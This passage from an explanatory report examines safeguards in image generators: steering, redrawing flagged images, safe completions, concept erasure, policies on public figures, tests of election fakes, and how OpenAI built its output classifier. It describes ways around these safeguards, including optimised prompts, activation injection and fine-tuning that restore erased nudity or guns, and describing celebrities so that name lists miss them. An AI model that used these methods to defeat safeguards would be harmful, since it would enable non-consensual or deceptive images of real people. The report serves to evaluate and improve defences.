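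Schramowski and colleagues also compiled the 4,703 prompts that later studies of erasure used, taking them from a public collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users. A toxic-language detector flagged only 1.5 percent of the 4,703. For sexual prompts, 35 percent of the unprotected model's pictures were inappropriate, and the four settings cut this to 23, 14, 9 and 6 percent. Across all categories, 9 percent of pictures were still inappropriate at the strongest setting, a share the researchers put at roughly the classifiers' false-alarm rate.

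A standard image-quality score worsened with each stronger setting, from 14.4 to 18.8 (lower is better). But in a user study, people rated the steered picture as equal or better about 63 percent of the time. The researchers took this as a slight preference for steering, but the figure includes ties, so it mainly shows that any loss in quality was hard to see.

Steering requires a model that has learned what nudity looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, contrary to the usual advice on filtering. Yet when they added steering to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, the combination did better than either measure alone. Filtering and steering can evidently work together as long as the model still learns something about nudity, as this one did.

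Steering changes how the picture forms, but the instructions for it are in the surrounding software, not in the weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave them out. In that respect, steering is more like an outside filter than like erasure.

### Redrawing a flagged picture

DALL·E 3 used a version of steering that started only after the model had produced a suggestive image. OpenAI wanted to prevent such images, especially of women, which an early version of the model occasionally produced from harmless prompts. Refusing those prompts would have blocked users who had asked for nothing sexual.

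The system first drew the picture normally, and a classifier OpenAI had built to detect racy images checked it. If the classifier flagged the picture, the system resubmitted the same prompt to the generator with a special marker. The generator then drew a new picture, using the classifier as it drew to steer away from images that might be flagged again.

OpenAI gives no formula, but its method is based on a known technique called classifier guidance. At each step, the software works out how small changes to the unfinished picture would alter the classifier's score, and shifts the picture in the direction that lowers the score. Safe Latent Diffusion gets its direction from a written list and from what the generator has learned, whereas DALL·E 3 got it from a separate model trained on labelled pictures. If that classifier missed a kind of racy picture, it would therefore not have triggered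 a second attempt or steered the generator away from such pictures.

The rate of unintended or borderline racy images fell to 0.7 percent in the launch version, on a set of prompts chosen because they tended to produce such images. The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not give the earlier rate or separate the effect of redrawing from the effects of other changes made before launch. It also covers only accidental results, not deliberate attempts to get explicit pictures. OpenAI describes the algorithm as a "nudge" for borderline cases.

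### Answering with an allowed picture

With a safe completion, the system gives the user a picture that stays within the rules instead of refusing the request. If someone asks for a nude portrait of a painter at work, for example, the system might draw the painter clothed, in the same studio and light.

OpenAI trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn hostile requests into safe ones.

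The system card does not describe the training. The term "safe completion" comes from OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-5, in which it penalised answers that broke the rules and rewarded the others for being helpful. Training a model to refuse teaches it mainly to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas safe-completion training can reward it for answering a doubtful request with something useful that the rules allow. OpenAI presumably rewarded pictures in a similar way, but it has not explained how it judged them.

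In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds, 6.7 percent of the pictures from thinking mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0 percent from the standard mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to safe-completion training. However, thinking mode also reasons at length and uses tools, and the company did not test it without that training.

It is also unclear which part of the system changed. The reasoning component may pass a milder instruction to an image model that could still draw the original request. Safe completion would then be a sophisticated form of prompt rewriting, and the forbidden ability would remain in the image model's weights, which would matter mainly if the weights leaked or the company released them.

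### What companies disclose

OpenAI has confirmed that it used steering in DALL·E 3 and safe completion in Images 2.0. It doesn't list concept erasure among the safeguards for either product. It also doesn't list redrawing flagged pictures for Images 2.0, so it is unclear whether the company still does this. Classifier guidance was designed for diffusion models, and the newer generators may not be diffusion models.

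Stability AI has disclosed that it filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and it released the first version of Stable Diffusion with a simple output filter that users could switch off. Researchers can examine the weights of an open-weight model for signs of further changes, but they can't tell from a hosted product's pictures alone whether it uses erasure, steering, safe completion or a rewritten prompt.

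A company that offers only a hosted service may also see little reason to erase concepts, because users can't remove its filters and erasure could make the product worse at harmless requests.

### Inside defences and outside filters

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of protection on the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also tested their own method, also called SafeGuider, which rates the string of numbers that represents a prompt. If the prompt rates as unsafe, the software removes words until it rates as safe, while keeping it close to its original meaning.

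The table shows how much nudity each defence removed, compared with the unprotected model, and how many harmless prompts still produced a picture. The user prompts are the sexual prompts in Schramowski and colleagues' collection. Software optimised the other hostile prompts to get past safeguards. The harmless prompts are 2,000 ordinary image captions.

| Defence | Type | Nudity removed, user prompts | Nudity removed, optimised prompts | Harmless prompts served |
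|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Inside | 81.0% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | Inside | 51.0% | −5.2% | 100% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | Inside | 67.6% | 42.5% | 100% |
| SafeGen (edits image layers) | Inside | 58.6% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Safety Checker (checks the picture) | Outside | 81.0% | 78.7% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI's text filter | Outside | Not measured | Not measured | 99.0% |
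| GuardT2I (checks the prompt) | Outside | Not measured | Not measured | 52.3% |
| SafeGuider | Changes the prompt | 83.3% | 82.6% | 100% |

Safety Checker, the simple filter that came with Stable Diffusion, removed as much nudity as erasure did on the user prompts and considerably more on the optimised ones, while blocking fewer than one harmless prompt in a hundred. It probably did better on the optimised prompts because it doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. The negative figure for medium-strength steering means that the model produced slightly more nudity with steering than without it.

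The defences inside the model returned a picture for every harmless prompt, but those pictures tended to match their prompts slightly less well. Qi and colleagues scored the match at 28.4 for the unprotected model, 27.8 for erasure and 26.3 for medium steering. SafeGen was an exception, with almost no loss of accuracy. The Safety Checker filter scored 28.3, even with its blocked pictures counted, but it left a few users with no picture.

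Filters that read only the prompt served between about half and nearly all of the harmless requests. Qi and colleagues did not measure how much nudity these filters removed, but they did measure how often hostile prompts defeated each kind of defence. They counted a text filter as failing if it let the prompt pass, and a defence inside the model as failing if the model drew an unsafe picture. By these counts, OpenAI's text filter failed on 91 percent of the sexual user prompts and erasure failed on 32 percent. The gap overstates the advantage of erasure, since many prompts that pass a text filter would have produced a harmless picture anyway.

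For a hosted service, these results give little reason to prefer changing the model to using a good output filter. They apply less to open-weight models, where a user can delete the filter but has to retrain or otherwise manipulate an edited model to get around the edit. The results also come from a 2022 model, and methods developed for it may not work well on its successors.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, adapted several older methods to two newer open-weight models, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. With sexual prompts, 16.5 percent of unprotected FLUX pictures were unsafe. One older method, Erased Stable Diffusion, reduced this only to 15.4 percent, but it cut the rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 29.6 to 19.9 percent. Another, SAFREE, raised the FLUX rate to 20.5 percent.

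Xue and colleagues think that fixed interventions are unstable in these models because harmful meaning moves through many layers, from the text to the emerging picture. Their steering method, which selects where to intervene, lowered the rates to 8.0 and 16.2 percent. But when they used the protected FLUX model to generate ten pictures for each sexual prompt, a classifier flagged at least one picture for 30 percent of the prompts.

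### Gone or only harder to reach

In 2023, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* claimed that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the model's weights. Later work, some of it by the same researchers, has disproved this.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between destroying a concept and avoiding it. A model may have lost the ability to draw a dog, or it may still be able to draw one but avoid doing so when the prompt mentions a dog. Ordinary prompts cannot show which has happened, because the picture has no dog in either case. The researchers therefore used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles, then looked for the erased concepts in other ways.

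The version of Erased Stable Diffusion meant for nudity and objects showed the erased concept in 1.0 percent of pictures with ordinary prompts, and in 31.8 percent when software searched for inputs that would bring it back. For the narrower version, which edits only the layers connected to the prompt, the figure rose from 3.6 to 65.9 percent. Both versions seem mostly to avoid the concept rather than remove it.

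Some methods come closer to destroying the model's ability to draw a concept. One directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, and the concept's rate stayed at 0.6 percent under the same search. But a classifier recognised unrelated things in only 52.2 percent of that model's pictures, compared with 70.4 percent after Erased Stable Diffusion. STEREO resisted the search nearly as well and did similar damage. When a model treated with STEREO finished images that the original model had begun, the erased concepts still returned in 21.2 percent of pictures. This is weaker evidence that the ability had survived, because the unfinished images may already have contained part of the concept.

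In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested nudity, which Lu and colleagues did not, along with objects, styles and copyrighted characters. They left the prompts and weights unchanged and altered the activity inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, to find the features that responded to a concept in the original model but responded less after erasure. They then added the original responses back while the edited model was drawing.

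The technique brought nudity back in 48 to 77 percent of test pictures across five erasure methods, according to an automatic detector. Adding random features of the same size brought it back in at most 6 percent. Objects also returned easily, but most styles and characters did not. The percentages probably overstate how well the technique works, because they come from whichever of two versions did better on the test pictures.

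Shi and colleagues caution that the restored signal came from the original model, so the edited model may not have kept it. Their results show that an edited model can often still turn such a signal into a nude picture, so erasure had left much of the ability to draw nudity in place.

People can also weaken an erasure unintentionally by personalising an open-weight model with a few photographs. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took a model from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed guns and trained it on four pictures of a dog. The success rate for requests for a gun rose from 2 to 24 percent. Two other common methods of training on the same subject raised it to 6 and 10 percent.

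Li and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads, small units that combine information from the prompt and the picture. Some heads change very little during ordinary further training, and in an erased model they tend to drift back towards their original behaviour, so an erasure that depends on changes to them fades. The researchers therefore kept the 30 most stable heads fixed during erasure, so that the edit would change other parts of the model. With this protection, further training on the dog raised the success rate for guns from 0 to 6 percent, compared with 34 percent without it.

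For plain requests, fixing 30 heads chosen at random worked about as well as fixing the stable ones, with a final rate of 4 percent. Choosing the stable heads made a difference for one set of hostile prompts, which succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when the heads were random. These figures are for erasing guns, which are a much more specific target than nudity.

No current method reliably withstands deliberate retraining on the erased concept itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for their own method and for weight editing in general, and Creţu and colleagues found the same weakness in filtered models. Users of a hosted service usually can't retrain the model, but the company retrains it whenever it updates the product. Retraining on just four pictures of a dog can partly restore a model's erased ability to draw guns, so a company that relies on erasure needs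 to test for the erased concept again after every update.

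## Requests for named public figures

Typing a famous name is the easiest way to request a fake of a real person, because the model has often learned the face already, so the user doesn't need a photograph. In 2023, OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E 3 from depicting any public figure. In 2025, it began to allow pictures of famous adults in ChatGPT, except those it considered harmful.

### Four measures in DALL·E 3

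Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave a prototype to a small number of early users. Across more than 100,000 of their requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, a little under 2.6 percent. It then extended its protections so that a request for a named politician had to get past four of them.

ChatGPT handled each request first and could stop it by declining to write a prompt for the image model. A blocklist then caught the names of specific public figures in the text.

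Rewriting a request was gentler than refusing it, because the user still got a picture, ideally of someone other than the person named. ChatGPT already expanded short requests into detailed prompts, and OpenAI had it remove the names of public figures as it did so. In OpenAI's example, a request for Kim Jong-un in a floral shirt, playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, became a request for "a political leader" in the same shirt on the same beach.

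Finally, an output classifier checked the finished picture and blocked it if it showed a public figure. OpenAI does not explain how the classifier recognised people. It presumably learned from pictures of particular individuals, in which case it also depended on a kind of list, made up of faces.

OpenAI had all four measures in place at launch, which makes them safety by design as Thorn uses the term. None of them changed what the model could generate, and the prototype could reliably produce images of public figures on request.

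### Famous people nobody had named

A list of names was not enough. The prototype sometimes drew a recognisable star when a user asked for a celebrity without naming one. This is unsurprising, because training pictures captioned with a particular role or kind of fame often show the same few faces, so a description of the role can produce one of them.

Removing a public figure's name from a prompt doesn't always keep that person out of the picture. OpenAI illustrated this with a prompt in which ChatGPT had replaced Nelson Mandela's name with a description of a respected elderly politician, keeping his age, race and profession. A vaguer description would have hidden him better but produced a picture further from the user's request. OpenAI's testers also found that they could deliberately get pictures of known figures by describing them.

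Someone also has to add each newly famous person to a list of names, and the list doesn't distinguish the singer James Brown from a customer of the same name who wants a birthday card. An output classifier avoids these problems because it checks the face in the generated image. It can still mistake a lookalike for a celebrity, or miss a celebrity whose face it isn't equipped to recognize.

### What OpenAI's tests found

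OpenAI tested the measures on 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures. A program checked each image for a face, GPT-4 tried to identify the person, and human reviewers checked the identifications. Public figures appeared in 2.5 percent of the prototype's images and in none of the images made with the added measures.

The number for the prototype seems low for a model that could reliably draw public figures, probably because OpenAI tested it with its existing protections switched on, likely including some rewriting. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the added measures but gives little indication of what the model would have drawn without any protections.

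A test that finds no public figures in 500 images can also miss rare failures. If the true rate were 0.6 percent, 500 independent images would contain no public figure about 5 percent of the time. With a 0.6 percent rate, 250,000 requests would produce about 1,500 pictures of public figures.

OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from its early users, chosen because they were likely, based on earlier results, to produce public figures. Many of these prompts did not ask for a famous person as directly as GPT-4's did.

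| Outcome with the launch version | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused, for example because of the output classifier | 29.0% |
| An image without a public figure | 36.5% |
| An image with a public figure | about 0.7% |

The system refused nearly 63 percent of these prompts. Among the rest, roughly one in 50 still led to a picture of a public figure. The 29 percent that the image component stopped had already passed ChatGPT, so relying on the chat model alone would probably have let many more through. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the output classifier stopped and how many were stopped by other checks in the image component. It also doesn't report how many of the refused prompts were harmless.

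During the 2024 American election campaign, OpenAI still had ChatGPT refuse requests for images of real people, including politicians. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024) reports the company's estimate that ChatGPT rejected 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, JD Vance and Tim Walz in the month before the vote. The total shows that demand was high and that the rule affected many people. The estimate doesn't cover requests that got through, or separate out rejected requests for jokes and school projects.

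### The change of March 2025

OpenAI dropped the general ban when it built image generation into GPT-4o. According to its addendum to the model's system card, adult public figures would be subject to the same safeguards as people in uploaded photographs. OpenAI would still try to block realistic pictures of public figures under 18, as well as violent, hateful or erotic images that broke its rules. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

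The new rule is harder to enforce than the old one, which required the system to recognise a famous person. The system now has to assess how a picture would affect that person, which often depends on facts outside the picture. For example, a realistic image of a senator shaking hands with a gangster contains no nudity, blood or hate symbols, but it could be a smear, depending on whether the two ever met and how the user presents the image.

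The opt-out still requires the system to recognise individuals. If OpenAI enforced it by name alone, it would have the same problem as in 2023, when the model drew people the prompt had not named. The addendum does not describe how OpenAI enforces the opt-out.

The change also shows that a company can loosen the protections placed around a model as easily as it can tighten them. Companies that want to adjust their rules based on experience will value this flexibility, but people who relied on the ban have less reason to welcome it.

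### For and against allowing famous faces

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour at the time, made the fullest case for the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang argued that employees of AI companies should not be the "arbiters" of what others may create, and that they repeatedly fail to foresee the good uses people find. The software developer Simon Willison singled out this point as one that resonated, and also noted how far OpenAI had relaxed its policies (Willison, 2025).

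Jang conceded that public figures are a difficult case because news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can conflict. But a ban on famous people requires someone at the company to decide who is important enough to protect, while an opt-out lets people decide for themselves. OpenAI adds in its addendum that the change allows educational, historical, satirical and political images. A ban on all public figures stops forgers, but it also stops a teacher from illustrating a treaty signing.

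Jang also objected to how companies usually weigh such decisions. When they ask whether better memes are worth the risk of hurting somebody, they compare small, everyday pleasures with hypothetical worst cases, and they nearly always choose to avoid the risk. They also tend to ignore the things people never make because of a ban, since these are hard to count.

Critics object first that the people depicted have not given permission. BGR, a technology news site, called it problematic that ChatGPT could now create deepfakes so easily, and recalled the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a deepfake video that used her likeness. For politicians, a good reply is that cartoonists have never needed permission to depict them, and political satire would not survive long if they did. This reply is weaker for actors, who make a living from their appearance, and for pictures that pass as photographs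 rather than drawings.

Deception is a more serious problem. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how a fabricated encounter between recognisable people can serve as visual "social proof" for an accusation. Its examples include false pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and invented group portraits linking the New York politician Zohran Mamdani to Jeffrey Epstein. Bernard (2026) writes in *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that people can now hardly tell generated images from genuine ones. The arrest pictures date from 2023, however, when OpenAI was moving towards a ban, and a ban at one company does little to stop fakes made with other companies' tools.

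OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* presents the watermark and metadata that mark a picture as generated as part of the answer to deception. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* mentions a hoax photograph of a hospitalised senator that Google's watermark detector helped to debunk. But somebody has to run the check, usually after the picture has spread. Viewers who have learned to distrust pictures may also dismiss genuine ones.

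The third objection is that opting out takes work. A person has to know that the option exists, and a request to one company doesn't bind any other. People who don't know they can opt out haven't consented by failing to do so. Soon after the launch, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

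Jang's argument about arbiters supports letting people decide about their own likeness, but it doesn't favor an opt-out over an opt-in, because both would let them decide. An opt-in would not protect satire, because few politicians would volunteer to be mocked. An opt-out protects satire only of politicians who haven't opted out, which is odd for a policy meant to defend political speech. A company could let politicians opt out of realistic pictures but not cartoons, though OpenAI does not make that distinction in its descriptions of its opt-out.

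Jang expected some people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, and said that research and more precise technical controls had made the new policy possible. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested there may be other motives too, including competition from the more permissive xAI and political pressure to moderate less. Both explanations may be true. The policy is defensible if the more precise controls can separate satire from convincing smears, which outsiders can test.

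### Consent first in Sora 2

Six months later, OpenAI chose nearly the opposite default for video. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2 would not generate videos of public figures from text prompts, and it blocked other real people unless they had consented through cameos, a feature that let users allow others to put them in videos. OpenAI initially also restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people.

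The company tested the filters on videos from a version of the model that it had set up to comply with requests, so the results describe the filters alone. The filters caught 98.4 percent of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4 percent of harmless ones. They also caught 96.0 percent of sexual videos without a real likeness and 95.5 percent of videos containing forbidden political persuasion. These results cover harmful content and do not show how reliably Sora detected the use of a face without permission.

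When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested Sora, the app produced a person only if the user tagged that person's cameo. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports this result, but also says that the detection company Reality Defender used more sophisticated methods to create deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release.

Sora's rules were also loose for dead people, who cannot set up a cameo. Users recreated Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams. MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI released new policies after Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies raised concerns. After complaints about demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., the company promised stronger protections in a joint statement with King's estate. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's new position that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over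 the use of their likeness. Estates could ask OpenAI to exclude someone, whereas living people had to consent before Sora could use their likeness. Fortune found it unclear how the company would distinguish a public figure from a historical one.

When CJR asked why Sora was stricter than ChatGPT, OpenAI pointed to the risks of hyperrealistic video and audio. That distinction was reasonable in 2025, but OpenAI has since given a similar warning about still images from Images 2.5. By that reasoning, stricter rules for still images would make more sense now than when OpenAI relaxed them.

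### Rules and practice in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so a realistic fake that viewers could take for a photograph needs consent, but an obvious caricature does not. The policies also ban impersonation, defamation and non-consensual intimate content. They do not mention an opt-out for public figures, although OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) still offered one in July 2025.

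That older guidance is oddly stricter about editing images of public figures than about generating them. It forbids users from editing a picture of any real person without explicit consent, but acknowledges that ChatGPT can generate images of public figures from text and leaves it to those figures to object. A user could therefore need a president's permission to alter a photograph but not to generate a new scene by naming the president in a prompt.

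OpenAI also prohibits political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing "scaled" messages, including pictures, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A single joke about a candidate probably falls outside that definition. A single damaging fake might too, in which case it would be prohibited only if it broke the likeness rule or another one.

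Tests give a better idea of what users can make with Google's and xAI's generators. In October 2025, the Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest.

| Product | What the Tow Center found |
|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | Allowed all fifteen |
| Meta AI | Declined only Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT | Allowed about half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris |
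| Gemini (Google) | Long among the strictest, but after an update that month allowed realistic images of Trump, Biden, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo |
| Sora app (OpenAI) | Showed people only through their own cameos |

Grok and Meta AI both allowed requests to depict Mamdani, but neither produced an accurate likeness. The test shows whom a product would depict in one fairly mild scene, but not how it would handle an accusation of a crime. CJR doesn't explain why ChatGPT declined the others. Those figures may have opted out, or the system may have blocked images of them at a protest.

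Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that by October 2026, Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that xAI and X Corp. had not obtained valid consent to use personal information for sexualised deepfakes.

The evidence on Midjourney and Microsoft is older, from March 2024, and doesn't establish what either company allows in late 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, found that Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus all produced misleading images of voters and ballots despite having specific policies on election disinformation. Midjourney did worst, failing in 65 percent of test runs. Only some of the tools were vulnerable to prompts about candidates.

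### False scenes of politicians

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether OpenAI's new image generator would produce political fakes. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published shortly before the American midterm elections, reports that the generator produced images spreading false claims about candidates in 80 percent of cases.

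OpenAI's own figures are very different. When it tested the main model in Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 0.35 percent of the political prompts led to one that would have reached the user, compared with 1.06 percent for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one and three failures in about 282 political prompts, and OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant. The failure rate was 1.64 percent in a category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. That category also covers religious figures and other matters, so the rate for fakes of real people alone can't be determined from it.

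The gap between 80 percent and less than 1 percent may be partly due to different prompts, and probably also to different definitions of failure. NewsGuard counted images that conveyed a false claim about a candidate, whereas OpenAI counted images that an automated grader judged to violate its policies. A plausible picture of a candidate in an embarrassing but non-violent situation could count as a failure for NewsGuard and as a safe image for OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's filters may enforce its rules well, but the rules, or how the grader applies them, may still permit much of what worries critics.

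In an earlier NewsGuard test, run while the ban was in force, 20 prompts based on false news stories produced misleading images 16 times with Grok, nine times with Midjourney and only twice with DALL·E. The contrast with the 2026 result is consistent with the relaxed ban having made political fakes easier to produce. But the prompts differed and the model had also changed, so the two tests can't show how much of the increase came from the policy.

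The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested a broader range of false election scenes between February and August 2026. Most involved invented people or documents, such as a stranger stuffing ballots into a drop box. Every tool produced convincing false content. The researchers repeated their tests on six image generators in October, and Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements. Meta AI had become more permissive, producing a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

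The improvement was at OpenAI, where ChatGPT now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, after occasionally producing realistic fakes before. Ahmed calls this a modest change that other companies could copy. It also fits the argument over public figures unusually well, because a cartoon can still make a political point but is much less likely to pass as evidence. NewsGuard's result, published days later, makes it doubtful that this approach worked as well for fakes of candidates. A cartoon can also spread a false claim if readers believe the claim regardless of the picture.

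### People without a famous name

These rules about names don't help private people. A generator has usually been trained on too few pictures of an ordinary person to have learned their face, so typing a colleague's name produces a stranger, and blocking the name would prevent nothing. A classifier that recognises celebrities won't recognise the colleague either, and OpenAI described its opt-out form as being for public figures.

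A malicious fake of a private person usually starts with an uploaded photograph, so protection depends on checking the upload and the requested edit. The likeness rule in OpenAI's 2026 policies covers everyone, famous or not, and the company's 2025 guidance requires explicit consent to edit anybody's picture. But filters can't check consent, and the person depicted may never learn that somebody uploaded the photograph.

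Sora's original design protected people better than any list of names could. It excluded real people unless they had set up a cameo, so a schoolteacher got the same protection as a film star without having to do anything. OpenAI later relaxed this rule as well. A company note, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates to 23 March 2026, allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* required users to attest first that the people shown had consented, but someone who wants to humiliate a former partner could attest to this falsely.

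## Detecting explicit images

Companies rely heavily on classifiers to stop sexual images because a classifier can usually detect whether the person in a photograph is naked, even though it cannot determine whether that person agreed to the photograph's use.

### What the words reveal

When a user plainly asks for pornography, a prompt classifier can stop the request before the generator runs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that scores text in 13 categories, including sexual content. OpenAI tested it with a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules. Out of a maximum of 1, the classifier scored 0.95 for sexual text and 0.87 for sexual text about minors.

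The classifier can check images as well as text in some categories, including sexual content, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI also publishes accuracy figures only for text. A developer who relied on this tool alone would therefore have no dedicated check for sexual images of children and no published measure of how well it recognises sexual images of adults.

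When OpenAI tested early versions of DALL·E 3, it found that harmless prompts could produce images that its rules forbade, and it gave this as a reason for using several layers of protection. For example, a prompt for a person enjoying a picnic in a park occasionally produced suggestive images. A prompt classifier could not have prevented this without blocking the prompt entirely, even though it usually produces an ordinary picnic scene.

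An output classifier does not depend on how the prompt is worded, so it usually lacks the context the prompt provides. The same picture of a naked torso could be intended for a leaflet about skin cancer or requested as erotica.

### Building an output classifier

OpenAI describes in unusual detail how it built the output classifier for DALL·E 3, which was designed to detect "racy" images, meaning those that could contain nudity or sexual content.

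The classifier has two parts. CLIP, a model that OpenAI had earlier trained to match pictures with captions, turns each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. A much smaller model turns those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI trained only the small model and left CLIP's weights unchanged. Training therefore takes little compute, and the small model can use the distinctions CLIP has already learned.

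The small model needed many labeled pictures to train on. OpenAI first used a text classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and gave each picture the label of its prompt. This saved people from looking at the pictures, but many of the labels were wrong, since an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture.

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft tool that scores how racy a picture is. The tool's yes-or-no labels were unreliable, so OpenAI ranked the pictures by score, had people check 1,024 of them spread across the ranking, and used their answers to choose a better cut-off. It then relabelled the whole collection with that cut-off.

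The classifier tended to miss pictures that were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI made training examples of this kind from 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless pictures, replacing a region covering a fifth of each harmless picture with a racy image. A classifier trained on these alone might have learned to detect pasted rectangles, so OpenAI made a matching set with another harmless picture in the same region. The classifier could then tell the two sets apart only by what the pasted region showed.

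The classifier originally scored only a square from the middle of each picture, which left out the ends of wide or tall pictures. In the last change, made after the classifier was trained, OpenAI had it score three overlapping squares and used the highest score.

The table shows the results after each change. The last column covers 64 difficult racy pictures, many of which had only a small offending area.

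| Version | Racy images caught, main test | Harmless images flagged, main test | Hard images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 10.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's scores | 87.4% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 48.4% |
| Pasted-in regions | 88.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% |
| Three crops | 88.1% | 10.4% | 78.1% |

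The finished classifier caught 50 of the 64 hard images, while the original had caught one. On the main test, recall barely changed and the false-positive rate fell by more than half. Cleaning the labels brought the largest gain on the hard images and the largest drop in false positives of any single step.

Checking three crops of each image helped more after OpenAI had improved the classifier. The crops caught one more hard image with the original classifier and nine more with the final version, probably because it had learned to recognise a small explicit region once it was in view. The false-positive rate did not change, which is odd because checking three crops should produce at least a few more false positives. Perhaps the images in the main test were square, so all three crops covered the same area.

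The 78 percent figure comes from only 64 pictures, so the true rate for similar images could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 87 percent. OpenAI also does not explain how it chose the 64, or whether it looked at them while deciding what to change next. If it did, the classifier may do worse on hard images that were not used during its development. However, detection also rose on a separate set of pictures from DALL·E 3's early users, from 73.5 to 93.9 percent.

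After pictures with pasted regions were added to the cleaned-label setup, an overall accuracy score on the main test fell from 95.7 to 95.6, while detection of the hard images rose by 27 percentage points. A company that tracked only the overall score would have seen no reason to keep the pasted pictures.

### When almost every image is harmless

How often a block is justified depends on how rare explicit images are, as well as on the classifier. If p is the share of all pictures that are explicit, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

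precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

The top line shows the share of pictures that the classifier blocks correctly. The bottom line also includes the harmless pictures that it blocks by mistake.

Suppose users generate a million pictures, of which 1 in 1,000 is explicit, and a company blocks every picture flagged by a classifier with the same final test results as DALL·E 3's.

- Of the 1,000 explicit pictures, it blocks 881 and misses 119.
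- Of the 999,000 harmless pictures, it blocks about 103,900.
- Of the roughly 104,800 blocked pictures, 881 are explicit, or 0.84 percent.

The classifier catches nearly nine in ten explicit pictures, but more than 99 percent of the pictures it blocks would be harmless. For half of the blocked pictures to be explicit at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10.4 percent to about 0.09 percent.

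The example does not describe what DALL·E 3's users experienced, since no company could sell a product that blocked a tenth of all harmless pictures. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and OpenAI does not publish the real share or the score at which its live system blocks an image. The false-positive rate in real use is probably much lower than in tests, because test sets tend to contain more swimsuits and bare shoulders than ordinary requests produce, and a classifier would rarely mistake a logo, map or cartoon dog for nudity. DALL·E 3 could also redraw a flagged picture instead of refusing, so a user with a harmless request could still get an image after a false alarm.

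In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for detecting CSAM that nobody has catalogued before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on pictures uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The article also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because if 52 percent as many flags include the same number of correct ones, each flag is 1.9 times as likely to be correct.

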